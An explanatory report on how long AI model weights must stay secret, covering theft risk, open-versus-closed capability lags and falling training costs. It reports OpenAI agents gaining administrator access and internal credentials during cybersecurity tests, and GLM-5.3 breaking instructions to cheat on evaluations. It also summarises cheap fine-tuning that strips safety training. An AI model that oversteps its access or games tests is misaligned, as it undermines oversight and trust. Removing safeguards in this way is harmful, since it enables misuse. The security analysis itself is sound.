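# How long AI model weights need to stay secret

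## What model weights are and what a thief gains

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of a network of simple calculations influences another, and together they determine what the model produces from a given input. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars to find good weights, and they guard the file that holds them because anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The secret loses value over time because rivals build equally good models, and some of them publish their weights for anyone to download. A developer, or a government worried about theft, therefore has to decide how long a file needs to stay secret and how much security is worth buying for that period.

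Training produces the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, has the network predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, and keeps adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international panel, calls this first and most expensive stage pre-training. In post-training, the developer refines what the model can do and how it behaves, which includes training it to refuse dangerous requests. After that the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer passes a user's input through the weights and generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

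Training a model costs far more than running it (inference), which is why the weights are worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief can obtain the weights without the chips, data and unpublished methods needed to reproduce them from scratch.

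Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the best measurement comes from a model with public weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits (half a byte) each, which accounts for about 1.4 terabytes of the total. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. The largest closed models are probably bigger. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that the leading ones of April 2026 had three to five trillion weights. Elon Musk put his company's Grok 5 at six trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. If those numbers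 are roughly right, the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) take up between 1.5 and 12 terabytes, depending on the number of bits per weight, and fit on a single large hard drive.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, so that everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Many people can use a model while its weights stay secret because, as Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, almost no users need direct access to the weights, including most researchers inside the companies. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. These models are often called "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers withhold the training code and data.

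Kimi K3 is open-weight and close to the frontier of mid-2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a score of 93.5, against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On CritPt, a much harder test, the model scores 23.4, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 28.6.

### What a copy allows

With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log it, block it, ban the account behind it, or change the model for all users at once. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that a thief runs on other machines.

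The most immediate gain is unmonitored use of the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues to list what sets downloadable weights apart, including the developer's inability to monitor use or withdraw access. The list concerns deliberate releases, but both points also apply to stolen weights. A hacking group that plans an intrusion through an ordinary account leaves a record with the developer, but it leaves no such record if it runs its own copy.

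A thief can also get rid of a model's safeguards. Some are separate programs that inspect requests and answers, and the thief can choose not to run them. Others are refusals that the model learned in post-training, which are stored in the weights and have to be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects evidence that this takes little work. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Another team removed safety training with roughly a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. Kimi K3 has forty times as many weights as the Llama model, so the cost for a frontier model would be higher, though still tiny compared with the cost of training one.

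Developers of open-weight models have begun to build in some resistance to this. They can, for instance, filter dangerous material out of the training data, or attack their own model before release to see how harmful it becomes, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues warn that a stolen closed model might lack any such preparation. Its developer may have relied on filters and account bans, which don't apply to the thief's copy.

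A thief can also keep training the model, perhaps to specialise it for writing attack software or to use it as the base for a competing product. Anyone can already download the best open-weight models, so a theft puts the thief ahead only by the gap between those and the stolen model. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported a widespread view that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by three to six months. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that a national adversary could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" by training a stolen model further. That estimate looks too high for most thieves, but it makes more sense for a model far ahead of anything public.

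Finally, the developer cannot get the copy back. Websites that host models can take down a posted file, which stops casual users, but a motivated holder keeps a local copy or finds another host. The developer's later repairs and improvements do not reach the copy either, so it stays as it was on the day of the theft while the developer trains better models.

### What the thief still has to supply

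According to RAND, a thief needs only two things to abuse stolen weights: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, the layout that determines which numbers multiply which. RAND added that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Experience with very large open-weight models suggests that a thief would need more than these two things.

A thief first needs chips to run the stolen model. Lambert estimates in a post on Interconnects that a model with eight trillion weights, his rough guess at the size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, would need on the order of 100 H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip. He puts the cost at about $10,000 a day, says the model might run very slowly, and asks readers not to treat the numbers as ground truth.

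Judging by a later guide from the cloud company Hyperstack, Lambert's chip count holds up well, but his price looks roughly twice too high at 2026 rental rates. The guide describes running Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. In proportion, a model with eight trillion weights would need about 91 chips and cost $4,400 a day. By either estimate, running one installation for a year costs a few million dollars, which a state, a company or a rich criminal group can afford but a lone hacker generally cannot. A thief who wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need many times the hardware, and would have to get it from suppliers who may ask questions.

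The thief also needs serving software, which splits the model across chips and keeps them all busy. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind the widely used serving program vLLM, describes adapting that program to a new model. Kimi K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Because the model has an unusual design, the team had to rework how vLLM stores intermediate results and write new low-level code for several of the model's components. Moonshot, the model's developer, helped by releasing some of its own code. Someone who steals a closed model gets no such help and has to write the software or steal it too. But Hyperstack got Kimi K3 running on H100s even though the official instructions did not list that chip, so a capable team can manage without official support.

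A model that writes software or breaks into networks works through a harness, a program that lets it run commands and read files. Lambert argues that leading systems owe much to their harnesses, and he expects Claude Mythos's harness to have innovations of its own. Figures from Moonshot AI suggest that the developer's own harness matters less, at least for coding. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness and 67.3 with another called mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, than with Moonshot's. These results cover only one model on two tests, but they suggest that a thief who failed to take the developer's harness could get most of the coding ability with a substitute.

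All of this takes skilled staff. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because using these models takes computing power and expertise. The same should hold for stolen models, unless the thief posts the file online and a cloud company sells access to it. These requirements also delay the thief, and weeks or months may pass between the theft and the first serious use of the file.

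### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. However, RAND counts one certain and one arguable case in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

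The nearest thing to a theft in 2026 came from OpenAI's own AI agents. While attempting cybersecurity tests, they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such access could be a step toward obtaining weights, but it is not evidence that any weights left OpenAI's systems.

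The lack of publicly known thefts should reassure us only a little. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret while using the model. The developer might never notice the theft, or might notice and not disclose it. Brundage raises the possibility that a company gets hacked and the public never finds out.

### Until when?

The confidentiality horizon of a model is the time after training during which disclosure of its weights would still materially raise risk. Whether the increase is material depends on what people could do without the weights. In discussing open releases, Bengio and colleagues call this increase marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The limiting case is a model that is already public, and RAND states that securing particular copies of it then has no value. The release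 of an equally capable open-weight model by another developer has nearly the same effect as publishing the closed one, provided that it matches the closed one at the dangerous task and not just on average.

Take two models whose weights a thief copies today, and suppose that the thief needs six months to put them to use:

- Model A is secret, and an equal open-weight model will appear in four months.
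- Model B is secret, and no equal will appear for three years.

A and B are both secret, but for different lengths of time. The thief gains nothing from A, because a free copy has been available for two months by the time the stolen one works. B gives the thief two and a half years of use that hardly anyone else has. Four months of good security was enough for A but would be close to useless for B.

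Peter Swire, then a fellow at the think tank New America, gave an early statement of the idea in 2015, writing about intelligence agencies in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*. American rules require agencies to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies, which Swire took as a sign that they were used to thinking about secrecy in decades. He argued that cheap computing, a technical workforce with little loyalty to secret institutions, and new surveillance methods were exposing secrets much sooner, perhaps within months or a few years. The law firm blog Alston Privacy summarised his advice as shifting policy from the "if" of leaks to the "when".

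Swire used "half-life" as a figure of speech and did not measure a rate of decay. He was also concerned with how long secrets last, whereas the confidentiality horizon is how long they need to last. Security is adequate when a secret lasts longer than its horizon. A developer can make the secret last longer with guards and encryption, but can't directly change the horizon, which depends mostly on what competitors do.

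The horizon also starts before the model is released, because the weights are worth stealing from the day training ends. Suppose a company tests a finished model privately for two months, then releases it as a service, and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after the release. If the open-weight model ends the added risk, the horizon was eight months, and the first two passed before the public knew the company's model existed.

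## How long closed models stay ahead of freely available ones

The largest part of a model's horizon is usually the lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Estimates published in 2025 and 2026 range from about two to eight months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what evaluators tested and what they counted as a match.

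### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, an evaluator gives many models the same tests, combines each model's results into one score, and plots the scores against time. One line shows the best closed model available on each date, and another shows the best open-weight model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

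The newest measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December this lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

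The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a theft. If the two models really are equal, anyone could get a model as good as Fable 5.1 without stealing it from 4 November, and the further wait for a better open-weight model is relevant to the secrecy of newer closed models.

Looking back in this way can also understate the lag. Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January, another scores 120 in March, and an open-weight model scores 105 in June. The first closed score of at least 105 came in March, which gives a lag of three months. But the open-weight model took five months to catch up with the January model and is still well behind the March one. A developer wants to know when another model will match its own, and that can take longer than the published lag.

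### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open-weight model as caught up once the difference in scores was no longer statistically significant.

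Individual cases varied a lot around that average. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a month after Anthropic released it. On Raschka's index, the same Llama model was 71 days behind, so the choice of index can double a short measured lag.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how much earlier the best closed models had reached the same level. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

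The four-month average counts an open-weight model as caught up even if it beats the closed model in only one recalculation out of twenty. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months, with the same models and data. Six months is probably the better figure for deciding when a secret has stopped mattering, since a model that only just passes the looser test is more likely to be weaker than its rival than equal to it. The rise from three months to four between the two studies is less meaningful, because Epoch changed its method and four months lies well inside the earlier confidence interval.

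Raschka's figures for individual releases show no clear trend either. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at that point, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, the longest recent estimate. CAISI compares American with Chinese models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, so the result is also an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones.

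CAISI borrowed its scoring method from school exams, where some questions are harder than others. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each test question as having a difficulty δ. The chance that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

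DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on that scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the leader, scored 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

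Lags of this length also occur in less familiar skills. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Hacking ability

In assessing the risk of theft, a model's dangerous abilities matter more than its general score, and evaluators have measured hacking more thoroughly than any other dangerous skill. The most detailed public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (July 2026). It reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025.

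The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest are meant for a technical person with little security experience, while the eight hardest normally need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model got five attempts per task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months earlier.

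The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

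UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track during a long job. The comparison models all date from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. That GLM-5.2 quickly matched a February model is therefore poor evidence that anyone would match the April models as fast.

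Later that month the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

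Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of an attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

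The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3, but a lower limit is easy to work out. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 about 41% on ExploitBench. OpenAI had released that model on 23 April, 95 days before the weights of Kimi K3 came out. Since Kimi K3 scored clearly lower, its lag at exploit writing was more than three months, and possibly much more. (CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21% in its own report against 24% in the joint one, so scores move a few points between set-ups.)

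In the joint test, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right comparison here because a thief would run a stolen copy the same way. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker could use its hacking ability without modifying the model.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported the results of a version of the Epoch index built from hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the best closed models of October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), who give these scores in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some rest on only a few tests.

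Epoch's figure of six to seven months describes the gap as of October, but GLM-5.3 was available before then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) discussed it as an open model in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* on 21 August. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, so its hacking ability was exclusive to closed models for at most about five and a half months. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

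Lyptus Research, a group of safety researchers, measured hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months across 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study also found that this task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the lag implies that the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could.

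The table collects the main results in order of date.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average, January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
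| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by December |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind closed models vary widely. On the tests DeepSeek reported, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. On UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not the best closed model of its time. CAISI's general score put it eight months behind.

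Part of the difference comes from private tests. Once a test is public, a developer can tune its model to that kind of question, and the questions may end up in the training data. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. The two tests contain different kinds of problem, so tuning may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it can't have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

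Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public tests. It lists this as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

Another reason old tests hide differences is that they become too easy for the leading models. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every test belongs to the period when it was written, and that it is a mistake to compare models from different periods on one fixed set of tests. CAISI's mathematics tests no longer separate the leaders. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition problems, so an evaluator who used only that test would have found no lag.

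The lag also seems to grow with the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. A real intrusion is a long task, so the longer lag is probably closer to what an attacker would experience, even though the simulated networks have no defenders.

Scores can also mislead when a model reaches the right answer by cheating. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in some evaluations but carried out multi-stage attacks in others. Closed models also cheat on tests, so it is hard to say whether cheating makes the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

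The longer estimates should get more weight when judging the value of a stolen model. A thief wants the model for real work, which resembles the long and private tests more than the public ones, and the stolen model still has some advantage over a free one that only roughly matches it. For 2026, a lead of about six to eight months seems reasonable for general ability, and about five to seven for hacking. The 14 months it took to match GPT-4 suggest that an unusually strong model would stay ahead longer.

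UK AISI found that tasks which Claude Opus 4.6 and the freely available GLM-5.2 both solved every time cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. Once a freely available model is good enough for a job, it may also be cheaper to run, which gives an attacker even less reason to steal a closed model's weights.

### The months before release

All of these lags start on the day a closed model becomes publicly available, so the time the developer held the finished model back has to be added:

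months of secrecy needed = months held before release + lag after release

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January, tests it internally for three months, and offers it to customers on 1 April. An equally capable open-weight model appears on 1 August. An evaluator counting from release would correctly report a lag of four months, but the weights had to stay secret for seven months, counted from the end of training. A thief who copied them in the first week of January would have had nearly seven months to set up and use the stolen model. If the lag were six to eight months, the same three months of testing would mean the weights had to stay secret for nine to eleven months.

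OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024, which Epoch AI uses as its publication date, and released it on 16 April 2025. On 25 July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight version of Qwen3 that scored 145.8 on Epoch's index, against 147.3 for o3. Given the uncertainty in both scores, that would probably count as a match under Epoch's generous rule. If so, the lag was a little over three months from o3's release but seven months from its announcement. Under the stricter rule, o3's lead lasted until January 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, nine months after o3's release and 13 after its announcement.

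Even the announcement date may be the wrong starting point for measuring the hold. OpenAI must have had a working model some time before 20 December, which would make the hold longer. But it may also have kept training o3 until April, which would make the hold shorter for the final weights. Outsiders rarely learn when a developer finished training, so most estimates of the hold are lower limits.

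Companies hold some models back from public release much longer than others. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October, a visible hold of only 13 days. Some models never go on sale. Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, and that this probably makes the true lag longer than its estimate. Outsiders cannot measure the lag for a model that stays inside the company.

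Developers of open-weight models also delay releasing their weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Evaluators don't need to correct for this delay separately if they count from the day the weights became public, as Raschka does.

### When the same ability runs at home

Few people have the chips to run an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3, so it also matters how much later an equally capable model can run on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

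Epoch has not updated that finding, but its May 2026 data allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted form of a model with 35 billion weights, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The difference is within the margin of error, so "about a year" still looks right. At four bits per weight, a model of Qwen's size takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Small models may well do worse on long and unfamiliar tasks than such scores suggest, as larger open-weight models do.

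The second date matters mainly for lone hackers, who could not afford to run a stolen frontier model anyway. States and rich criminal groups can use large open-weight models as soon as they are released, so the first date determines how long stolen weights give them an advantage. The second date is closer to an outer limit, after which almost anyone can have roughly the same ability and keeping the old weights secret protects very little.

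### Biology

None of these lags measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. UK AISI warns that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, but this result describes its safeguards and can't be used to estimate a lag.

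The closest evidence on dangerous biological ability comes from general science tests. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, while Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released two months earlier, scored 72%. A few weeks later, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75%, against 83% for the closed Mythos Preview. These results suggest a short lag in scientific knowledge, but dangerous biological ability probably also depends on practical skills, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, which the tests do not measure.

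The lag between closed and open-weight models could be longer or shorter in biology than in hacking. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve coding, which also improves hacking ability, but the market for skill at handling pathogens is much smaller. Some developers of open-weight models also filter dangerous biological material out of their training data, which would lengthen the lag if it works. But a single developer could end the lag by skipping the filtering and publishing a model that is good at laboratory work.

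## Why matching a model gets cheaper

A rival can match a leading model within months partly because doing so costs less than the leader paid. Developers keep improving their methods and data, so training a model to the same capability takes less computation, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. Chips also get cheaper, and useful ideas spread between developers. A stolen model therefore loses value as more organisations reach the point where they could train its equal themselves.

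### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and track how much computation developers need to reach it. They count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. If one developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a score in January and another needs half as much in September, the computation needed has halved in eight months.

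Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the usual approach is to fit a curve to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard collections of text. They started from a known rule for the prediction error L:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. More weights or more text mean smaller errors. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as adding weights and text, and that this effect grows by a fixed percentage every year. They then estimated the two growth rates, one for weights and one for text, from the errors of real models. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two rates together give the rate for computation. The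 computation needed to match a model had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

As a formula, this is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the computation the first developer needed, t is the number of months since then, and h is the halving time in months. With h = 8:

- One year contains 12/8 = 1.5 halvings, so matching the model takes about 2.8 times less computation.
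- Five years contain 60/8 = 7.5 halvings, so it takes about 180 times less.

If the compute needed to match a model halves every 8 months and chip prices stay the same, the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would fall to about $28 million after one year and $430,000 after five. The five-year figure is very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of 5 months would make the model about 4,100 times cheaper to match after five years, while 14 months would make it only about 20 times cheaper.

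The eight-month rate is historical and may not continue. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies a saving of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues saw no saving that large in their data. They also warn that the trend is not good evidence that a very small model could match a very large one. The formula does better over shorter periods. For a two-year gap, it predicts that matching a model will take an eighth of the original cost. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price.

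### Newer estimates

The eight-month figure leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of progress. Estimates published in 2025 and 2026 range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold savings a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. It estimates the effect of extra computation by comparing Llama models within each of three generations, since Meta used the same methods and data for every model in a generation. It attributes the rest of the progress at the frontier to methods and data, and concludes that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. But each generation contained only four models, and the plausible range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving a year.

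Two other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, estimates a factor of about 3.5 per year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about four per year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several score levels, it draws a line through the models that used less computation than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold.

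The yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's score is the right measure for judging a theft, because it covers everything that makes an existing model easier to match, including distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. However, the estimates are unreliable. At one score level the compute needed falls twofold a year, and at the next level down it falls 30,000-fold. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers tune newer models more closely to the tests, and that some newer models need less training but more computation for each answer. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

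Experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes cut it by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments didn't test post-training or text written by other models. Since all the methods and text were public, 1.6 looks more like the minimum a rival can gain without inside knowledge.

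In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the compute saved by better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. They took a small modern model and removed its improvements one at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew from 8 times to 29 times within their experiments as they raised the performance target.

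Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of computation for a notable model in 2023 but far less than GPT-4 took. They estimated that new methods had cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or about 2.1 a year. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between more weights and more text account for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, small developers have gained far less from new methods than large ones, and the formula is too optimistic for anyone with little computing power. But the estimate relies on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated its results across five powers of ten.

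The Epoch essay reviews most of this evidence and estimates about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the two studies by Ho and colleagues, calls the evidence shoddy. Tenfold still seems the best single estimate for a rival trying to catch up, because the lower estimates mostly leave out post-training and the highest ones depend on a few models.

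The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation could match the leader's present model.

| Source | What it covers | Saving per year | Halving time | Time to close a tenfold gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 27 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 22 months |
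| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on many tests | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
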